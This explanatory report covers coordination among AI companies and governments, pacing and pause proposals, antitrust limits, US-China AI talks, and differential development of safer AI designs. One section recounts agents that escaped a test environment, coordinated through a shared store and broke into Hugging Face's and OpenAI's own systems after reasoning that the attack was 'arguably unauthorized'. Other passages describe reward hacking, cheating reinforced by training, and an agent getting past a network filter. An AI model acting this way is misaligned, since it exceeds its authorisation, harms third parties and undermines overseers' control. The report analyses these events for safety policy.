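# Coordinating AI development across countries and companies, and speeding up safer alternative designs

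## Why coordination and the choice of design are proposed together

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A small number of companies do this work, most of them in the United States and China. Their systems now write software, carry out research tasks and find security flaws in other organisations' computers. Two proposals for making the work safer are coordination and a change of design. Under coordination, companies and governments would agree how fast, and on what terms, to build and release the most capable systems. A change of design would direct research money, computing power and public demand towards kinds of AI that differ from today's autonomous agents and may be easier to trust. Someone could argue for either proposal alone, but the reasons for combining them start with how companies build AI today.

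### From text predictor to agent

A frontier system begins as a large language model, a program that takes in text and estimates which word or part of a word comes next, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the developer runs the model on a huge amount of text, compares each estimate with what came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it hasn't been trained for a particular task.

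In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader (a person or a program) scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. If the developer also gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it take many steps before the grader scores the result, the product is an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. Progress has been quick. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a major AI company, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at such companies.

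A grader measures only part of what the developer wants, and an agent can learn to raise its score without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. In a well-known example, which also appears in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

The size of a training run has a simple measure, the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the computers perform. For a standard language model a rule of thumb gives

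training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × words or word-parts of text.

About two of the six operations make the prediction, and four work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion word-parts of training text would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Rule-makers like this measure because a developer can calculate it before the run starts, and because very large runs need large, expensive sites. Some proposals set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. But training computation is a rough guide to danger, because better methods reach the same ability with fewer operations, and the count leaves out the computation that a finished agent uses while it works.

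### The break-in at Hugging Face

That last omission mattered in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said these agents were using exceptionally large amounts of reasoning effort. They were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some of them used a shared software store as a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Together they found a way onto the internet and began to look for solutions on outside services. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then gained administrator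 control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own networks. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

The intrusion did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer, by cheating, but had read that the grader would also check the method, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not do.

The damage seems to have been modest. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told an audience in Helsinki that no critical data had gone missing, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. The same article puts the number of agents involved at up to 700. Early accounts also stressed the absence of malice. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test, and Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's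 own analysis, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The August account is less reassuring because it reproduces the written reasoning of an agent that described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly out of scope, then weighed those doubts against the goal of solving the task. Ignorance of the boundary therefore doesn't explain the attack well, at least for some of the agents.

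OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment, the match between a system's behaviour and its developers' intentions, as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. On the security side, OpenAI was running the test with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products, and it had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On alignment, OpenAI's analysts found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. These findings are the most relevant evidence for the choice of design, but they come only from OpenAI. The research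 groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, Fortune reported in August 2026.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expected many other models, including openly available ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If that is right, no company can solve the problem just by fixing its own test environment.

### The difficulty of being careful alone

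The obstacle is a collective action problem, in which every party would gain if all held back, but each has reason not to do so alone. Two developers, for example, may both prefer shared caution to a race. But the worst result for either is to be careful while the other hurries, because it loses its position and still has to live with whatever its rival builds. If neither can tell what the other is doing, both may hurry. Good information about each other may be enough to prevent this if both want shared caution most, but if each would most like to hurry while the other waits, an agreement also needs penalties.

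Companies describe their own position in much these terms. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's leaders complain of taking safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They also mention a pause in September that hurt them competitively, but don't say how much. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. These are interested parties, because a company that has slowed down benefits if common rules slow its competitors too. The incentive they describe is still plausible, and governments face a similar one, with national security at stake and no higher authority to enforce an agreement.

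An agreement can cover development (what companies train, and when), deployment (what they release, and to whom), or both. Rules on deployment are easier to check, because outsiders can see a product on the market far more easily than a training run. But those rules don't cover models that are never released. OpenAI never planned to release the internal research model that drove the break-in at Hugging Face, so a rule about releases would not have applied to it. Companies also use new models internally between training and release, above all to help build the next one. Amodei wants companies to assess risks before each training run and before internal use, as well as before a commercial release, UA.News reports. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it lets a new frontier model work on improving its successors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

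### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The idea of steering research towards safer kinds of technology is older than today's AI companies. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term in its title to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that bans are weak because a technology with large commercial potential will probably be developed somewhere, and for the most dangerous technologies a single breach could be fatal. He thought people have more influence over the speed and order of inventions, so he proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

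Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, arguing that a lock is worth having even though it will not stop a determined burglar. History gives some support to both. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews attempts to restrict technologies from margarine to nuclear weapons and finds none that fully succeeded. Bans tend to hold when the necessary equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single body decides, and they tend to fail under the opposite conditions. Frontier AI is a mixed case because training needs conspicuous hardware, as nuclear weapons do, but demand is intense and several companies and governments make the decisions. A finished model is also a file that anyone can copy, much like the encryption software that the United States tried and largely failed to contain in the 1990s.

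Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, restated Bostrom's idea for a wider audience. In a post announcing the work, Sandbrink and colleagues explained that discussion of it had so far stayed within a limited community. Their version makes use of the ways in which one technology can reduce the risk of another, by changing which comes first. They distinguish three kinds of protective technology, which Sandberg, one of the co-authors, explains in his chapter:

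- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as electronic locks on nuclear weapons do.
- Defensive technologies leave it unchanged and reduce the harm it can do.
- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit at less risk.

Sandberg gives wildlife vaccines as an example of a substitute. Some researchers have suggested immunising wild animals with a vaccine carried by a virus that spreads from one animal to the next. This would be cheap, but an engineered virus that spreads by itself is a hazard. A vaccine delivered without a virus could immunise the animals more safely, so the differential approach is to develop that one first.

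It is less certain how far the idea can be relied on. The first version of *Differential technology development* presented it as a "principle" of responsible innovation; the revised abstract offers it as "one lens" that may help to generate options. Nielsen's main objection is that well-informed people disagree about what counts as protective. A missile shield can defend a country, for example, but it might also make that country feel freer to strike first. Advanced AI is an even better example. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, among the technologies worth speeding up, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now.

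Beckstead (2015), in *Differential Technological Development*, put numbers on this last question for a philanthropic funder. He used a 2008 conference survey whose median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. He spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015, about 0.16 points a year, and assumed that safe advanced AI would remove that risk. Getting AI a year sooner then lowers total risk unless it raises the risk from AI itself by more than 0.16 points, or roughly 3.3% of its starting value. If twenty more years of safety research would halve the AI risk, each lost year adds 0.125 points, so hurrying slightly lowers total risk. But if AI is ten times as dangerous as everything else combined, an increase of 0.12% in its risk is enough to make hurrying the worse choice. Beckstead had little confidence in the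 survey's figures, but the exercise is useful because it shows how easily the result changes. The case for slowing AI down depends on either AI making up a large share of the total risk or extra years of preparation being unusually productive.

### What a safer design would add

The choice of design would directly affect how productive those years are. Alternative designs depart from general-purpose agents trained by imitation and reward, and their supporters favour them because they may be safer. Candidates include systems that only estimate what is true and systems that may act only within proven limits. Sandbrink and colleagues call such alternatives substitutes. The measures OpenAI took after July, such as tighter isolation and closer monitoring of agents' reasoning, are instead safety technologies, which leave the basic kind of system in place.

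The argument for combining them is that coordination gives developers time to build a safer design. After a pause alone, developers would resume work on the same kind of agent, perhaps with better safeguards. A safer design alone has to compete with agents that already have years of investment behind them, and if it gives up some capability, the first company to adopt it falls behind. This is a collective action problem, and an agreement that binds competitors would reduce that company's disadvantage.

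The two efforts also need different amounts of agreement. Sandberg draws on what he and others call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose holding back is the right decision and each developer, judging independently, has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly going ahead. With *n* developers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for five developers and 88% for twenty. Restraint therefore gets less stable as the number of parties grows. The same arithmetic helps a protective project. If twenty funders each have an independent one-in-ten chance of backing it, the chance that at least one does is also 88%. Work on alternative designs can therefore begin before any treaty exists, although finding one funder is much easier than persuading every frontier company to switch.

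The argument for favouring safer designs is open to doubt. Sandberg expects differential development to work best for protective technologies with simple, direct effects, and poorly for general-purpose ones, whose consequences are hard to predict. An alternative design capable enough to replace today's agents would be general-purpose almost by definition. Because demand for AI is so strong, Sandberg places his hopes in techniques that make it safe. OpenAI's findings connect the misbehaviour in July to training by reward, which is a reason to take an interest in systems built without it. But only reward-trained agents were involved, so the incident cannot show whether replacing them would work better than repairing them.

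So far the companies have mostly chosen repair. On 30 November Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei said the time would go mainly into protecting the model against theft and improving its alignment. The same day OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Neither company proposes to stop development, as Diario TI notes in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. On design, OpenAI's leaders wrote only that shared standards must "accommodate different technical approaches", which allows for an alternative design but doesn't promise to support one.

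## Coordination among AI companies

Anthropic's decision in November to postpone training its next model bound only Anthropic. Since 2018, companies have also made promises that take their competitors into account. These promises differ in what triggers them and in whether outsiders can check them.

### Promises made in advance

The oldest commitment, in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, is also the most far-reaching. OpenAI worried that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems better than people at most economically valuable work, could become a race with no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. The details would be set in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed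 within two years.

If OpenAI carried out this promise, it would drop out of the race, and the rival wouldn't have to promise anything in return. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and it has little reason to decide that one is. The Charter names nobody to check its judgment. *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as a safeguard, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, leaves it out, as Euronews (2026) reported, though the new principles do foresee working with other AGI projects on safety. The Charter stayed on OpenAI's website, so it is unclear whether the promise still holds.

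A company can follow a safety policy tied to capability thresholds without judging its competitors. The company decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. When a model reaches a threshold, the company must add the safeguards it specified. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works this way, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready.

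Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. American frontier companies are so closely matched that such a lead may seldom exist. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports, which let outsiders see the company's reasoning but don't stop a training run. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, values Anthropic's reports but doubts that anyone could write reporting requirements that an unwilling company would find hard to game.

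A company can also make its restraint depend on its rivals' restraint. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines an Anthropic essay on AI systems that build their own successors, in which the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This removes the fear of being the only one to stop. But the terms are hard to meet, because several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

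The most developed plan for such a pause comes from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. As Felstead describes it, the plan has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to reduce the risk.
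5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Nobody has put the full scheme into practice. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all developers to pause training for six months, without any of the scheme's mechanisms in place. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

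### Sharing warnings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its members have since agreed to share information when one of them discovers vulnerabilities, threats or dangerous capabilities in frontier AI. Because the companies build their models in similar ways, a weakness in one company's model may well exist in the others' models too, and an early warning gives them time to fix it.

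A warning doesn't oblige anyone to slow down, though, and the member that makes the discovery has to recognise its importance before it can warn the others. An information-sharing agreement would probably have been little help before the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI didn't act on its own warning signs. Some companies also deal with each other directly. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

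### The pauses of 2026

The companies that paused work in 2026 announced their pauses one at a time, usually after something had gone wrong. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* traces OpenAI's first pauses to the Hugging Face incident. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Six days later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

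Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which only OpenAI could judge. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within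 its authorisation in internal tests. Anthropic's later delay to pretraining differs from these measures because it holds back the start of a new model.

The pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes give up progress without an agreement, even when it hurts them. But each company decided for itself what should trigger a pause and when it was safe to continue. The pauses with known end dates lasted days or weeks, and most covered only part of the company's work. They look more like temporary stops to fix specific problems than a slowdown across the industry.

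### The campaign for a common pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatories, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later it had more than 1,200 (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026).

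The statement asks for an ability to slow down but does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. That restraint probably helps explain its wide support. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, though signing it did not commit anyone to do anything.

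Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and argued that companies should slow down now, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Second, after the Hugging Face incident, he feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also answered an old objection that developers wouldn't know what to do with extra time. He thinks this was true in 2023, when models were too weak to show the relevant problems. Researchers can now study deception and cheating in real systems, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

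Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

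Anthropic committed only to the first step. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed variations of the plan. Altman said OpenAI would also take in evaluators. According to Outlook India, Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would not limit internal use, the source of Amodei's first concern. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, which left the second step without the government support it needs, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally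 Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto).

What the White House offered was the Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* sets out its four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and prevent it from hacking other systems
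- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the findings and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or settle on a testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described part of the deal as "police yourselves". None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train or release models. The Accord's main contribution to coordination is that Meta, whose chief executive had seen no need for a common slowdown, accepted the same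 outside checks as the other signatories. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged that governments might later write the measures into law.

By November, Amodei was asking for that law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement by AI, and a managed pace at the frontier. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He also defends what he calls a race to the top, in which a company that adopts a good practice puts pressure on others to copy it. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. This may work for practices that attract staff or customers, but it is less likely to work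 for slowing down, because a competitor can gain by speeding up.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside examiners with continuing, employee-level access to a company's AI development, so their work doesn't depend on a trigger such as a failed test or a new release. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks and considers them the key to verifying any promise about the pace of development.

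Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from the nonprofit METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question those redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

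Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and most will get less access than METR, the only one in the third tier. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

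The terms took some negotiation. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. This is a real problem, since details that a company considers valuable property can also be relevant to the risks of its models. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. thezvi concludes that the promise of employee-like access has not been fully kept.

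Another weakness is the small number of evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. To remedy this, Anthropic's plan for regulation includes a system to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Until something like it exists, embedded evaluators can report what they find but can't make the company stop.

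### What competition law allows

Any agreement on pace must also comply with competition law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between businesses "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, meaning without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead explains that a coordinated pause takes the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

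Antitrust risk grows with the strength of the commitment. A company that pauses on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, are easier to defend than a formal pact, although one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal pact to pause is the most useful arrangement but also the riskiest legally. The duties to notify, verify and punish that would make it effective also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists. OpenAI's old Charter promise could raise the same problem because it depends on an agreement with a rival to stop competing.

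Courts may not accept safety as a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competition on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act itself. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. Even so, a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. By 21 September, a lawsuit had already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of illegally agreeing to slow development at the possible expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

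Sharing technical warnings carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for AI, but adds that it doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on pace, capabilities or release dates. It recommends that companies define any joint work narrowly, limit the exchange of commercially sensitive information and keep making their own decisions. An existing statute on cooperative research offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight.

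Much of the dispute over an antitrust exemption comes from treating shared safety warnings and joint limits on the pace of development as the same thing. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption, and Lehane sees no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. Both can be right about shared warnings, but a joint limit on training would still be legally dangerous. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, whereas Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies sought a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

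The proposed remedies also differ in the kind of cooperation they cover. A bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt the sharing of threat information from antitrust law (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*), which would protect the kind of cooperation that is already legally safest. Felstead would like the antitrust agencies to issue guidance on when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason instead of being condemned outright. Companies can also bring a specific plan to the Justice Department for review. Felstead argues that the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop at defined thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he considers this the least likely solution in the near term.

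### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thinks these requests would create barriers that protect established companies from challengers. The Indian Express reports that Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and want a different structure for safety talks.

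Amodei's own wording gives these critics some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what a market leader would want. If every company slows by the same proportion, a company that is six months behind stays behind for longer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* mentions that Anthropic is also preparing to offer shares to the public.

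A limit does not have to cover every company. Anthropic's plan for regulation would place duties only on developers whose models are capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and it calls for reviewing the criteria at least once a year. Such a limit slows the leaders first and gives the others a chance to catch up. A challenger that reached the frontier would still have to meet the full requirements, including a risk report every six months and an independent evaluator, but complying would probably cost little compared with training a frontier model.

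The objection therefore applies much more strongly to limits that the leading companies agree among themselves than to limits that a government sets for the most capable models. Felstead wants the law to leave room for a pause but also opposes any general exemption from antitrust law, and would attach conditions to keep companies from using safety cooperation as cover for ordinary collusion. Amodei's shift from a waiver in September to legislation in November partly answers the criticism, but it also makes the plan depend on Congress, and a US law would not bind developers in China.

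## Channels between governments today

Limits that bind both American and Chinese developers would need an arrangement between the two governments. So far they have a dialogue, a promised channel for alerts and some broad statements from their presidents. The United Nations, a network of government testing institutes and a series of summits involve more countries, but none of them can stop a training run.

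### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the Americans wanted the talks to manage specific risks, while Beijing also wanted them to steady the wider relationship. The channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

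Trump and Xi agreed to try government talks on AI again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed. This time the trade negotiators took charge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on China relations for the United States, set up the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A commentary from Fudan University attributed the choice to the trade teams' frequent and stable contact, and expected the AI talks to lean towards trade matters such as export controls.

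Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met He and the negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). At that stage, Greer said, controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen them.

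The United States and China announced an agreement on 25 and 26 September, after Xi's visit to the White House. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the American term. The difference in terms probably matters less than the fact that neither announcement defines how serious an incident must be before one government has to tell the other.

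Bessent gave a fuller account in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", he said. He said the two governments had agreed to establish the alert channel, which suggests that it was not yet working. He also warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide.

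Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with a few narrow risks that both sides can treat as technical problems. Restrictions on releasing models might follow, but only after smaller steps have restored some trust. Sharing testing methods suits this approach because a government can explain how it tests for a dangerous ability without revealing how to build the model. But sharing these methods does not limit what either country trains.

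### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement from that interview. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and later of a rule that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover choices that armies make thousands of times a day, while the second might cover only the order to begin an attack.

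China's account is vaguer. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's report of the meeting contains no specific limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. Bessent's interview is therefore the main evidence that the understanding exists.

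The closest precedent is from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was narrower, but it concerned a decision that is rare and easy to identify. Human control is harder to define for ordinary military operations. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would satisfy Bessent's wording without exercising much control.

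Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding covers only military use of AI, so even perfect compliance would not change the race between companies to build more capable systems.

Trump conceded little on that race. He told NBC News that he and Xi considered guardrails a good thing, at least at a minimal level. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, B.T.'s *Trump* (2026) reported, citing Reuters. At the same summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. These positions are compatible if the guardrails are national and light, and an observer couldn't safely infer more than that from Shenzhen. It is also unclear whether officials held a separate session of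 the promised dialogue there, because the public accounts concern the presidents' own conversation.

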